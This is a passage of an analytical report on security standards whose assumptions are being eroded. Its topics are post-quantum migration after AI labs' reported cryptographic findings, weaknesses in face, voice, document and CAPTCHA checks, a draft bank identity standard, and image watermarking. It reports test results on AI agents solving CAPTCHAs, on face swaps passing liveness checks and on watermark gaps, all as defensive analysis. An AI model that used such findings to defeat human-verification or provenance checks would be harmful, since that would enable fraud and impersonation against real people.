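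### What doesn't carry over

The app and the server are both designed to choose the strongest algorithm when they negotiate, and the attacker is an outsider, but in an identity check the person asking for an easier method may be the thief. A thief who calls the bank and claims to have lost their phone is attempting a downgrade without altering any message, so checking that both sides saw the same conversation won't expose the lie. The bank has to make its recovery process as strong as the main check, or limit what a customer can do for a few days after recovery.

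A picture watermarked in 2025 keeps that watermark wherever people copy it. The watermark doesn't expire, and a detector can't negotiate a newer version with a file, so it has to go on recognising the 2025 version after it becomes unreliable. Users would then have to treat the result as weaker evidence. Similarly, an access rule can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The most serious difference is that a substitute may not exist. NIST could publish AES while Triple DES still worked because cryptographers know many kinds of problem that are hard for computers. A remote face check works only if a camera can distinguish a live person from an imitation. If AI imitations become too realistic to detect reliably, an improved face check may last only until the next model appears.

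The remaining alternatives often work differently and take much longer to provide. If the bank's branches can recheck 50 people a day, rechecking 10,000 customers will take 200 working days, or about nine months. The bank should know that figure before it names branch visits as the fallback in its assumption record. If nine months is too long, it can hire more staff now, recheck some customers in advance, or reduce how much money customers can move with only a face check.

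## Public-key cryptography: a retirement schedule overtaken by events

Public-key cryptography is easier to replace than a face check because substitutes already exist. The US government also set a date, years in advance, for retiring the older kind. That date has since changed, and in December 2026 officials told organisations to hurry, for a reason the original schedule hadn't allowed for.

Public-key cryptography gives each user a public key to share and a private key to keep secret. It lets a browser and a website with no earlier contact agree on a key for encrypting their messages, and it lets one side sign data so that the other can check where it came from. Both uses depend on the threat assumption that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. With RSA, that would mean finding the two prime numbers whose product is used in the public key. With elliptic-curve cryptography,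 it would mean working out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. The most common curve, P-256, has a strength of 128 bits.

A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

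### From 2035 to 2030

In May 2022, a White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. From 2027, agencies buying new systems that handle classified information must also choose quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed deprecating public-key algorithms with 112 bits of strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Algorithms with at least 128 bits, including P-256, would have stayed fully approved until 2035.

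Then the estimated size of the quantum computer needed for an attack fell. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney of Google cut that estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). The requirement had halved about every 17 months because of better methods rather than better machines. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The same month Google set a 2029 target for its own migration.

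In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that the US National Security Agency (NSA) cites as Executive Order 14412. It set federal deadlines at the ends of 2030 and 2031. On 27 October NIST (2026) published a report with timelines for federal agencies, and 37 days later it promised faster timelines.

Until October, the schedule had moved for reasons anyone could follow. The number of qubits needed was public, and an owner could have used it as the indicator for a capability trigger.

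### Why encryption has to move before signatures

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". Most signatures don't have this problem. For example, a browser checks a website's signature to confirm who is at the other end of the connection at that moment, so a forgery made years later can't affect that connection.

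Suppose the break comes at the end of 2035. A website can safely use its old signatures until then. But by Mosca's inequality, a hospital whose records must stay secret for ten years had to stop using the old encryption by the end of 2025. If the hospital finishes migrating at the end of 2030, as a federal agency might, the last records it encrypted the old way will be readable for the final five years they should be secret.

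Long-lived contracts and devices with permanent signature checks are exceptions, and need an early start too.

The web has followed this order. Martin reports that about 70 percent of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, already uses the new standard for agreeing on keys. Post-quantum certificates for websites are still in testing.

### AI results on old RSA keys and new lattices

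In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The retirement schedule worked in this case, because NIST had raised the minimum to 2,048 bits in 2013, so the danger is to old equipment that still uses the shorter keys.

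On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the lattices behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. An unreleased version of its Claude model found the results, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. Three of the papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures.

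Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest keys in the standards. Anthropic also found no better attack for ordinary computers.

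The result matters because of how the cost grows. Both standards use blocks of a certain size, n. For a fixed number of blocks, the new attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(log n).

With constants left out and logarithms to base 2, the attack takes 2^64 operations when n is 256 and 2^81 when n is 512. If the number of operations grew exponentially, doubling n would square it, from 2^64 to 2^128. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, so the speed-up doesn't apply directly to the keys people use. The constants left out here are also why the real attack takes so much computation.

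CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. It advised organisations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep to its existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

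### The findings that nobody has published

On 2 December, the NSA told operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies also denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in that statement.

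Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed a faster migration that day. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies had joined the call by 3 December. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to accelerate their migration, starting with high-risk systems. It also promised a more aggressive timeline for retiring the old algorithms, as Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*. NIST didn't name any affected algorithm, but when it expressed confidence it referred to the research Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) takes this to mean the lattice papers.

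Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses

- lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed
- do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards
- have nothing to do with the lattice papers
- pose no immediate threat to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

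### A real break or a precaution?

Most outside guesses point to elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. The NSA's guidance told operators to look for several algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that this covers P-256 and a similar curve, Curve25519, but not RSA. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the inference convincing and later heard from a source he considers reliable that somebody had broken P-256. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume RSA was affected too.

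Others see the warnings as a precaution. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into them and calls the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Some former government experts told Johnson that the moves had more to do with future uncertainty than with a significant break. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

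The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack needs fewer operations than its designers claimed. Suppose a new attack on P-256 needs 2^100 operations instead of 2^128. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about 40,000 years to complete it. If the attack needed 2^80, the same machine would take two weeks. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken in both cases. Schneier himself thinks the finding almost certainly doesn't expose systems in use.

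The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that the agency had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, so the list may simply repeat an old preference. Two other clues are harder to explain that way. Valsorda says the NSA went against all its earlier advice by allowing a popular hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, apparently because it was the quickest option available. Google, one of the eight companies that endorsed the warning, singled out P-256 the next day.

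A real weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore more likely than not, but there is no public evidence that anyone can exploit it. A bank should plan to replace P-256 within months, but it does not need to shut down its app immediately.

### What the schedule assumed

The 2035 goal assumed that no attacker would have a large quantum computer before then. Changes in the qubit estimates could warn that this assumption was in trouble. The schedule also assumed that nobody would find a better attack for ordinary computers, but that assumption had no indicator, owner or date. If Valsorda is right that the hidden attack runs on an ordinary computer, the second assumption failed.

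In its 2024 draft, NIST also assumed that algorithms would fail in order of their strength in bits, which doesn't measure how likely somebody is to find a better attack. The draft would have deprecated 2,048-bit RSA five years before withdrawing P-256. That order was already doubtful for quantum attacks, because breaking a 256-bit curve takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking 2,048-bit RSA. Now P-256 may fail first, and the NSA hasn't flagged RSA.

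A record for P-256 would have needed at least two entries, one for quantum attacks and one for attacks using new mathematics. The second entry would have had to rely on a guess at the yearly chance of such an attack being found, and on a tested fallback.

### Who could see the trigger

No published rule required anyone to act in December. The trigger was a private report from AI companies to the government, which most people who depend on the schedule couldn't see.

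*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic paused such research in October at the NSA's request, and that Google and OpenAI followed in November. If the findings prompted the October pause, some officials knew about them at least a month before the public warning. NIST issued its transition report during that period, and it is not clear whether the people who wrote it knew. Mozilla began moving away from P-256 without inside information.

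Some secrecy is justified, because a description of a mathematical attack gives an attacker most of what they need. But owners of standards don't need the method, only a decision about which algorithms they can still rely on. The federal identity guidelines already require keys to have at least 112 bits of strength, so P-256 no longer qualifies if it has lost more than 16 of its 128 bits. NIST could apply that rule by publishing a revised strength without explaining how anyone reached it. Naming the curve might prompt attackers to study it, but the NSA's list and Google's announcement have already done that.

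Vague warnings also do harm. Wheatley reports that Bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit curve, lost more than 20 percent of its value. In *The world is not ending*, an official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that people don't need to hoard food, trying to undo the effect of the government's own announcements. Soghoian fears a hurried upgrade without the years of planning and testing that organisations put into fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000.

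The NSA may soon control even more of the evidence. According to the Reuters report, it wants researchers at AI companies to hold security clearances for this work, and it wants to see any new code-breaking discovery first. Soghoian objects that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret. A standards body that relied on the NSA for warnings would have to trust it to put defence ahead of spying. NIST could reduce that dependence if some of its own cryptographers had access to the findings and the authority to withdraw an algorithm.

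Schneier expects a pause by US companies to preserve the assumption for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading US ones. If an American model made the discovery by the end of October, a Chinese one might be capable of it by the end of January 2027. The real gap may be longer, because the American models were unreleased and an equally capable model might not find the same attack. But migrations that take several years can't depend on the pause.

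### What can move in months

The deadlines now differ enormously, even though they all concern the same few algorithms.

| Announced | Whose systems | Finish by | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | US government | 2035 | About 13 years |
| March 2026 | Google | 2029 | About 3 years |
| June 2026 | US government | End of 2030 and end of 2031 | 4½ and 5½ years |
| December 2026 | Cloudflare | 2027 | Up to 13 months |
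| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Certificate issuers that use P-256 | 15 March 2027, for Chrome | 102 days |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now. They will move critical systems first. They can shorten the work so much because each controls most of the software and servers involved. A government has to coordinate thousands of suppliers, and some of its equipment has cryptography built into the hardware.

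The last row covers the least work. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys. Chrome users who visit a site that depends on one of these keys will see a full-page warning. Mozilla is making a similar change but has not set a date.

A little over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, but most of those keys belong to websites, not issuers. Google urges sites to replace their keys too, but has set them no deadline. It started with issuers because one issuer's key can sign certificates for millions of sites, so an attacker who derived it could impersonate any of them.

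Many site owners will have to replace their certificates by March, before they expire, because a certificate issued on the day of Google's announcement can last 200 days, until late June 2027. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, every affected certificate would have expired in time if issuers had switched within about eight weeks of the announcement.

Certificate issuers can meet the date without waiting for post-quantum certificates by switching to RSA or a larger elliptic curve, which browsers already support. Google expects post-quantum certificates to become available early in 2027, so many sites will migrate twice. The extra migration is reasonable if P-256 is weak, since waiting for the better replacement would leave P-256 keys in use.

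The usual order of urgency has partly reversed on the web. Replacing signatures could wait until there was a quantum computer, but not if somebody finds a practical attack on P-256 that runs on ordinary machines. Website certificates became the most urgent to replace in December, though an owner who ranks systems only by how long their secrets must last would put them near the bottom of the list.

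### When the replacement also looks weaker

Within three days, confidence fell in both the old algorithms and their main replacement. The NSA's advice initially surprised Schneier because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms for less time, which could make them easier targets for AI. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of its evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. That record shows that the process catches bad algorithms, but also that flaws keep turning up in ones that experts had taken seriously.

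Migration is still better as long as the replacement is less likely to fail than what it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 256-bit curve has a 30 percent chance of failing by 2035 and that ML-KEM had a 5 percent chance before the lattice papers. Even if the papers doubled that to 10 percent, moving to ML-KEM would cut the risk by two-thirds. A hybrid of the two would have a 3 percent risk if the failures were independent, though AI progress makes them less independent.

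The most common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519. If Valsorda's inference is right, Curve25519 has become weaker against ordinary computers, and ML-KEM would provide more of the protection than the hybrid's designers intended. This doesn't make the hybrid unsafe, since Anthropic found no better attack on ML-KEM for ordinary computers, but Curve25519 would be a weaker backup if ML-KEM were broken.

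CIRG recommends using the highest security level each system can support and hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key algorithm, even if they are less efficient. The NSA's list has only one general-purpose algorithm for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM at its highest security level. According to slides by Stern (2026), presented in March, the agency did not expect major revisions to the list during the transition. That expectation is a threat assumption, and it now needs an owner, an indicator and a fallback. A candidate for the fallback is HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 and which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, but its standard is not finished. Finishing it should take priority over setting another date, because a faster schedule moves more systems onto ML-KEM with nothing to replace it if it fails.

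## Identity checks: a worked design

Identity checks are harder to replace than algorithms. A standard for proving identity online usually combines several threat assumptions, and AI has weakened some of them far more than others:

- a live face or voice is hard to fake
- an image of an identity document is hard to forge
- a puzzle can tell people from machines
- a secret key stays in its device
- nobody can automate an in-person visit.

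Each of these checks needs its own assumption record. They are used for enrolment, which establishes who a new customer is, and for login, which establishes that the same customer has come back. A key on a phone works very well for login but can't establish who enrolled it, so the bank can't drop face and document checks just because its app works.

### Faces and documents

The most useful public test of enrolment checks is the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which evaluated commercial products at a laboratory in Maryland. The selfie-matching part used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The department set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure.

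| Check | Products tested | Met the minimum for stopping impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document's photo | 16 | 7, when the impostor was demographically similar |
| Spotting a forged document | 7 | 2 |
| Spotting a fake face while the user performs an action | 6 | 3 |
| Spotting a fake face with no action by the user | 12 | 1 |

Matching software is good at rejecting random strangers. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the customer.

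Document checks did worst. One product rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of fakes.

Forgeries have also become cheap. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground service whose operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. In the paper's tests of publicly available AI models, even the best missed more than 25 percent of synthetic identity cards it hadn't seen before. Commercial products may do better, but an image of a document is now weak evidence. The chip in a modern passport is much stronger, because the issuing state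 signs its contents and an image generator can't produce that signature.

Face checks work better. In the government test, the best passive product (one that asks nothing of the user) accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*).

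Those attacks put something false in front of a camera, such as a mask. An attacker can also replace the camera's video with a live face swap. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested such swaps against an experimental check that asks users to perform random actions. The check accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8 percent) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1 percent). With so few attacks, the true rate of accepted attacks could be above 8 percent. All the sessions came from six volunteers. One type of action made swaps from one of the tools harder to detect. The researchers advise re-evaluating the actions as attack tools change.

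Deepfake detection software can't be the only safeguard. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half their score on this collection, which left them close to guessing (guessing earns 0.5 and perfection earns 1). No commercial detector reached 90 percent accuracy.

### Voices

In one experiment, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Relying on call-centre staff to recognise a caller's voice is therefore a poor identity check.

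Staff may also turn away genuine customers. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2 percent of fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, though the game played the harder fakes more often. But they recognised only 64.1 percent of real recordings, down from 72.7 percent in the earlier study. People seem to have grown more suspicious without getting better at telling real voices from fake ones.

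Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a synthetic voice. Staff who judged like these players would flag about 360 of the 1,000 calls, at most one of them fake. Müller and Choong's software was right 94.5 percent of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, it would flag about 56 calls. A bank could give 56 callers an extra check, but it shouldn't hang up on them. Such software also tends to be less accurate on voice generators it wasn't trained on.

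### Puzzles

Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs. In May 2025, people solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every AI agent solved far fewer. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent across ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages. The other seven models tested scored between 9 and 74 percent, and scores fell under more realistic conditions.

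*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of CAPTCHAs in September. People solved 94.1 percent of them, three commercial models solved between 49.4 and 69.2 percent, and a small model trained for the task solved 71.7 percent. None of the models in these tests is among today's strongest.

A puzzle that machines solve 71.7 percent of the time provides very little information. If half of a site's visitors are machines, about 43 percent of those who pass will be machines. The puzzle can slow down a crude program, but a standard shouldn't count a pass as evidence that a visitor is human.

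### Keys and visits

AI can't produce a customer's secret key by imitating their face or voice, however realistic the imitations become, but someone may still be able to copy the key.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* distinguishes keys that can leave a device from keys that can't. A synced passkey, which replaces a password, is copied to the customer's other devices through an account. The customer can still sign in if a phone breaks, but the passkey's security depends partly on that account. At its highest assurance level, NIST accepts only keys locked inside protected hardware. Many passkeys also use P-256, so they need a new algorithm even if they can't be copied.

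The bank's app should also ask customers to enter something specific to the payment, such as the last digits of the recipient's account. NIST has made a similar change for logins. It no longer accepts a method in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve", because people who receive a stream of requests sometimes approve one just to make them stop. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other.

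AI has affected the in-person visit less than the other assumptions. Staff can feel a document and examine its special inks, although Das and colleagues list variation between examiners as a weakness. A criminal can carry a good forgery into a branch, but each attempt requires someone to turn up and risk arrest, so one gang can't make 10,000 attempts overnight. The bank should test its own staff with mock forgeries, because error rates from other examiners won't apply to them.

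### Restricted methods at NIST

NIST first published its identity guidelines in 2004, under another name, and revised them in 2011, 2013, 2017 and 2025. The second draft of the latest revision came out in August 2024, and the final version followed almost a year later. The revision added controls against forged media and injection attacks, in which false video or images enter a system without passing through its camera. According to iProov (2025), which sells such checks, some remote enrolment services must now analyse applicants' submissions for signs of AI generation.

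NIST also recommends that services continuously track measures such as failure rates, confirmed fraud and the time taken to correct mistakes. These would make good indicators for a capability trigger, but the recommendation doesn't include a level at which a service must act.

The "restricted" class comes closer to an expiry mechanism. Besides the unrestricted alternative and the migration plan, NIST requires a service that accepts a restricted method to warn users about the risk, cover it in a risk assessment and acknowledge that the risk will probably grow. When NIST withdraws the method, every such service should already have a working replacement and a plan for moving people to it, whereas under an ordinary approval that work would start only after the withdrawal.

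However, the class has no end date, no measured trigger and no deadline for NIST to reconsider, so a method can stay in it indefinitely. SecurityWeek quotes a 2016 draft that told builders of new systems to "carefully consider alternative authenticators" to login codes sent by text message, because criminals could intercept or redirect the messages. In its 2017 revision, NIST withdrew security questions altogether, partly because the answers are often private but not secret, but it only restricted text-message codes. The codes were still restricted in 2025, nine years after the draft.

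That may be the right decision for people with no other way to log in, but nobody has to show that it still is. Restricted status could instead end after four years unless NIST published reasons for renewing it. Remote face checks should have the same status now, while they still work, so that services have time to build an alternative.

### The EU's digital identity wallet

The EU's digital identity wallet is designed to last much longer. It is a phone app that will hold documents such as an identity card and a driving licence, and state registers will confirm what the holder is entitled to. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. By September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026).

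Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. A bank that had named the wallet as its fallback for January 2027 would be left without one.

The 2024 regulation behind the wallet has better expiry rules than most of the EU's digital laws. A certificate lasts up to five years, provided the wallet undergoes a vulnerability assessment every two years. The certificate ends early if the provider doesn't fix a vulnerability in time. After a serious breach, the member state must suspend the wallet, and must withdraw it if the problem isn't fixed within three months. These provisions combine an expiry date, a scheduled review and a trigger.

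Two years is still a long interval, enough for six doublings at a four-month doubling time. The breach rule also applies only after there is evidence of a security failure. A better rule would suspend the affected function after a failed test.

Better deepfakes threaten enrolment in the wallet, but not its use once it is on the right person's phone, because it then relies on keys and signatures. If a country lets people set up a wallet with a remote face check, a criminal who passes as someone else gets a genuine government credential in that person's name, and every bank that accepts it will mistake the criminal for that person. The regulation's five-year certification period is therefore reasonable for the app's design but much too long for a remote enrolment method. The Commission could give enrolment a separate one-year approval.

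### Proving that somebody is human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets people prove to an online service that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person only one. The holder could use it with many services, but the services couldn't link those uses together.

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. The offline assumption looks safe for years. After this month's disclosures, the cryptographic assumption needs a planning date, and issuers would have to be able to replace their algorithms.

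Credential holders are a more immediate weakness because they can rent out their credentials or let AI agents use them. A credential therefore proves only that somebody eligible for one is behind the account, not that a person wrote a given message. It can still make fake accounts expensive. If renting a credential costs $20 a month, 10,000 fake accounts cost $200,000 a month, while a capable machine can solve puzzles for very little money. The limit on accounts per person is looser if a service accepts several issuers, since one person could then open an account with a credential from each.

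The privacy protection also makes rented credentials harder to detect, because services that can't link a credential's uses can't easily tell when 50 of them have accepted the same one. Short validity would help, since a person who had sold a credential would have to keep renewing it for the buyer. The bank has little use for this design because it must know who its customers are, but the design would suit a discussion forum that now uses puzzles.

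### A draft standard for the bank

The table sets separate limits for a customer's proof and for the method that produced it. The figures are a starting point for a committee to debate.

| Proof | Accepted for | A customer's proof lasts | The method's approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face check plus a document's chip | Opening an account or replacing a lost phone | Two years | One year |
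| Key on the phone | All payments | One month, renewed automatically | Until the planning date for its algorithm |
| Text-message code | Seeing a balance and paying up to $100 | Ten minutes | Until the end of 2028 |
| Branch visit | Everything | Five years | Three years |

The proof from a face check can remain valid after the method's approval ends, because a deepfake tool that appears in 2028 can't have helped anybody pass a check in 2027. The two-year limit guards against ways of beating the check that the testers miss.

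The clauses behind the table might read as follows.

1. Voice comparison, puzzles and photographs of documents do not count as proof of identity.
2. Each quarter an outside firm makes 500 attempts to pass the face check, covering both false objects shown to the camera and false video. If more than four succeed, or if nobody completes the test, the bank stops enrolling customers by face within seven days.
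3. The bank then rechecks everybody who enrolled by face since the last successful test. It finishes within 60 working days and limits those customers' transfers in the meantime.
4. The bank keeps enough branch staff to meet that deadline, and sends somebody to customers who cannot travel.
5. A ten-year identity document supports online enrolment only through its chip. The digital credential made from it lasts one year and renews automatically while the issuer's register lists the document as valid.

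If four of 500 attacks succeed, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 2 percent. A face check that accepts 0.5 percent of attacks will fail this test in about one quarter out of nine, and one that accepts 1.7 percent, like the best passive product in the government test, will fail more than nine times in ten. The bank may have to use an active check, which turns away more genuine customers. If it turns away too many, the bank can allow more successful attacks in the test and lower the transfer limits for new accounts.

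The test should cover the whole process, including any human review. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a detector's score on a collection of fakes isn't evidence that the detector prevents attacks. A tester's attempt should therefore count as a success only if it ends with an open account.

Clause 3 determines how many staff the bank needs. If 800 people enrol by face each month, about 2,400 will have done so since the last quarterly test. If the bank's branches can see a combined 50 people a day, they need 48 working days to recheck them all.

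Clause 5 deals with passports and identity cards that are too expensive to replace early. A passport issued this month expires in December 2036, but its chip relies on the kind of public-key signature that US agencies must replace by the end of 2031. If ten-year documents expire evenly, half will still be in use after five years. Under the clause, the issuer can keep the booklet valid for in-person inspection while it changes the algorithm behind the digital credential at the next yearly renewal. This works only if the issuer runs an online register that banks can consult, and not all issuers do.

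### Who pays for stronger checks

Genuine users' chances of passing a face check depend on lighting and staff help, which they may not be able to control. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive products on 634 volunteers. In good light with staff helping, seven products wrongly rejected fewer than 3 percent of people on every phone tested. Four stayed below 3 percent on every phone when volunteers took their own pictures, and only one did in poor light.

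Their statistical model predicts that a product with a 1.4 percent rejection rate in good conditions would reject 2.8 percent of unaided users and 5.4 percent in poor light. If 10,000 customers had to repeat the check, it would reject 140 in good conditions and 540 in poor light. The type of phone can matter even more. In poor light, one product rejected 66 percent of people using an iPhone 14 and 4 percent of the same group using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

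A bank that required a face check every few months would therefore keep locking out some of the same people, including those whose phones work poorly with the check or whose homes are badly lit. This is the main reason for the two-year validity in the table. It is also a reason to publish rejection rates by phone model, age and skin tone alongside the attack results, since a supplier can easily improve one by making the other worse.

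People who can't use the main check need an alternative, which should be slower but not easier to pass. A customer who has lost a phone and can't pass the face check could regain access to their balance at once. They could make transfers again after visiting a branch or waiting three days while the bank contacts them at the address already on file. Three days without transfers is a hardship for someone with rent due, so staff need to be able to approve an urgent payment to a recipient the customer has paid before.

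Stronger checks also create collections of face data and documents that criminals would like to steal, and customers can't change their faces after a theft as they could a password. NIST advises comparing biometrics on the user's own device where possible, because a central system is a bigger target. On-device comparison works for unlocking a key but not for enrolment, where the bank has to see the evidence itself.

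The bank's one good reason to keep the enrolment videos is that, if the face check fails a test, better software could re-examine them and spare many of the 2,400 customers a trip to a branch. For this, the bank needs only the videos made since the last successful test. It could keep each video encrypted for 120 days, which covers a quarter and the time to report the next result, then delete it and keep only the date, the version of the check and the outcome.

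## Watermarks and provenance labels: a worked design

A bank can recheck a customer's identity if it has doubts, but a picture already in circulation has only the marks its maker gave it. Suppose a newspaper receives a photograph of a long queue outside one of the bank's branches. If the photograph is AI-generated, printing it could start a real run on the bank. The picture editor can check for an invisible watermark or a signed record of the file's origin, or use software to look for traces of AI generation.

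### Three ways to recognise an AI picture

The company behind an image generator watermarks each picture by making changes that people can't see but a matching detector can find. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, works on images, video, audio and text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining SynthID* that the designers want the marks to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Meta's Pixel Seal watermark hides 256 bits in each picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) counts that mark as present if the detector recovers more than 75 percent of the bits. An unmarked picture should match about half of them by chance. If each bit were a fair coin toss, fewer than one unmarked picture in a quadrillion would pass.

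A text watermark uses the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it, and anyone with the key can later check whether the words in a text fit that key.

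C2PA is an industry standard for signed records of how files were made. A camera or program attaches the record to a file and signs it with a secret key. Any later change to the file breaks its link with the signature, as C2PA explains, so software can detect the change. A record can help show that a photograph is genuine or that a picture was made by AI. Files can lose their records as people share them, but since version 2.2 of the standard, software has been able to use a watermark to recover a lost record, according to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, from a company that issues certificates.

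Detection software needs no mark, because it looks for the traces that generators leave among the pixels.

The threat assumptions differ:

- a watermark protects readers only if generators add it and nobody can remove or forge it without spoiling the picture
- a signed record also needs cooperation from the maker's software, and its signing key must stay secret
- detection software must keep up with new generators.

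The assumption that generators mark their output can fail without any technical attack, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can use software that adds no mark. Sixteen of the 26 recent image generators in the *AIGI-26* (2026) test collection are open-source, and downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months.

### Detectors on pictures in circulation

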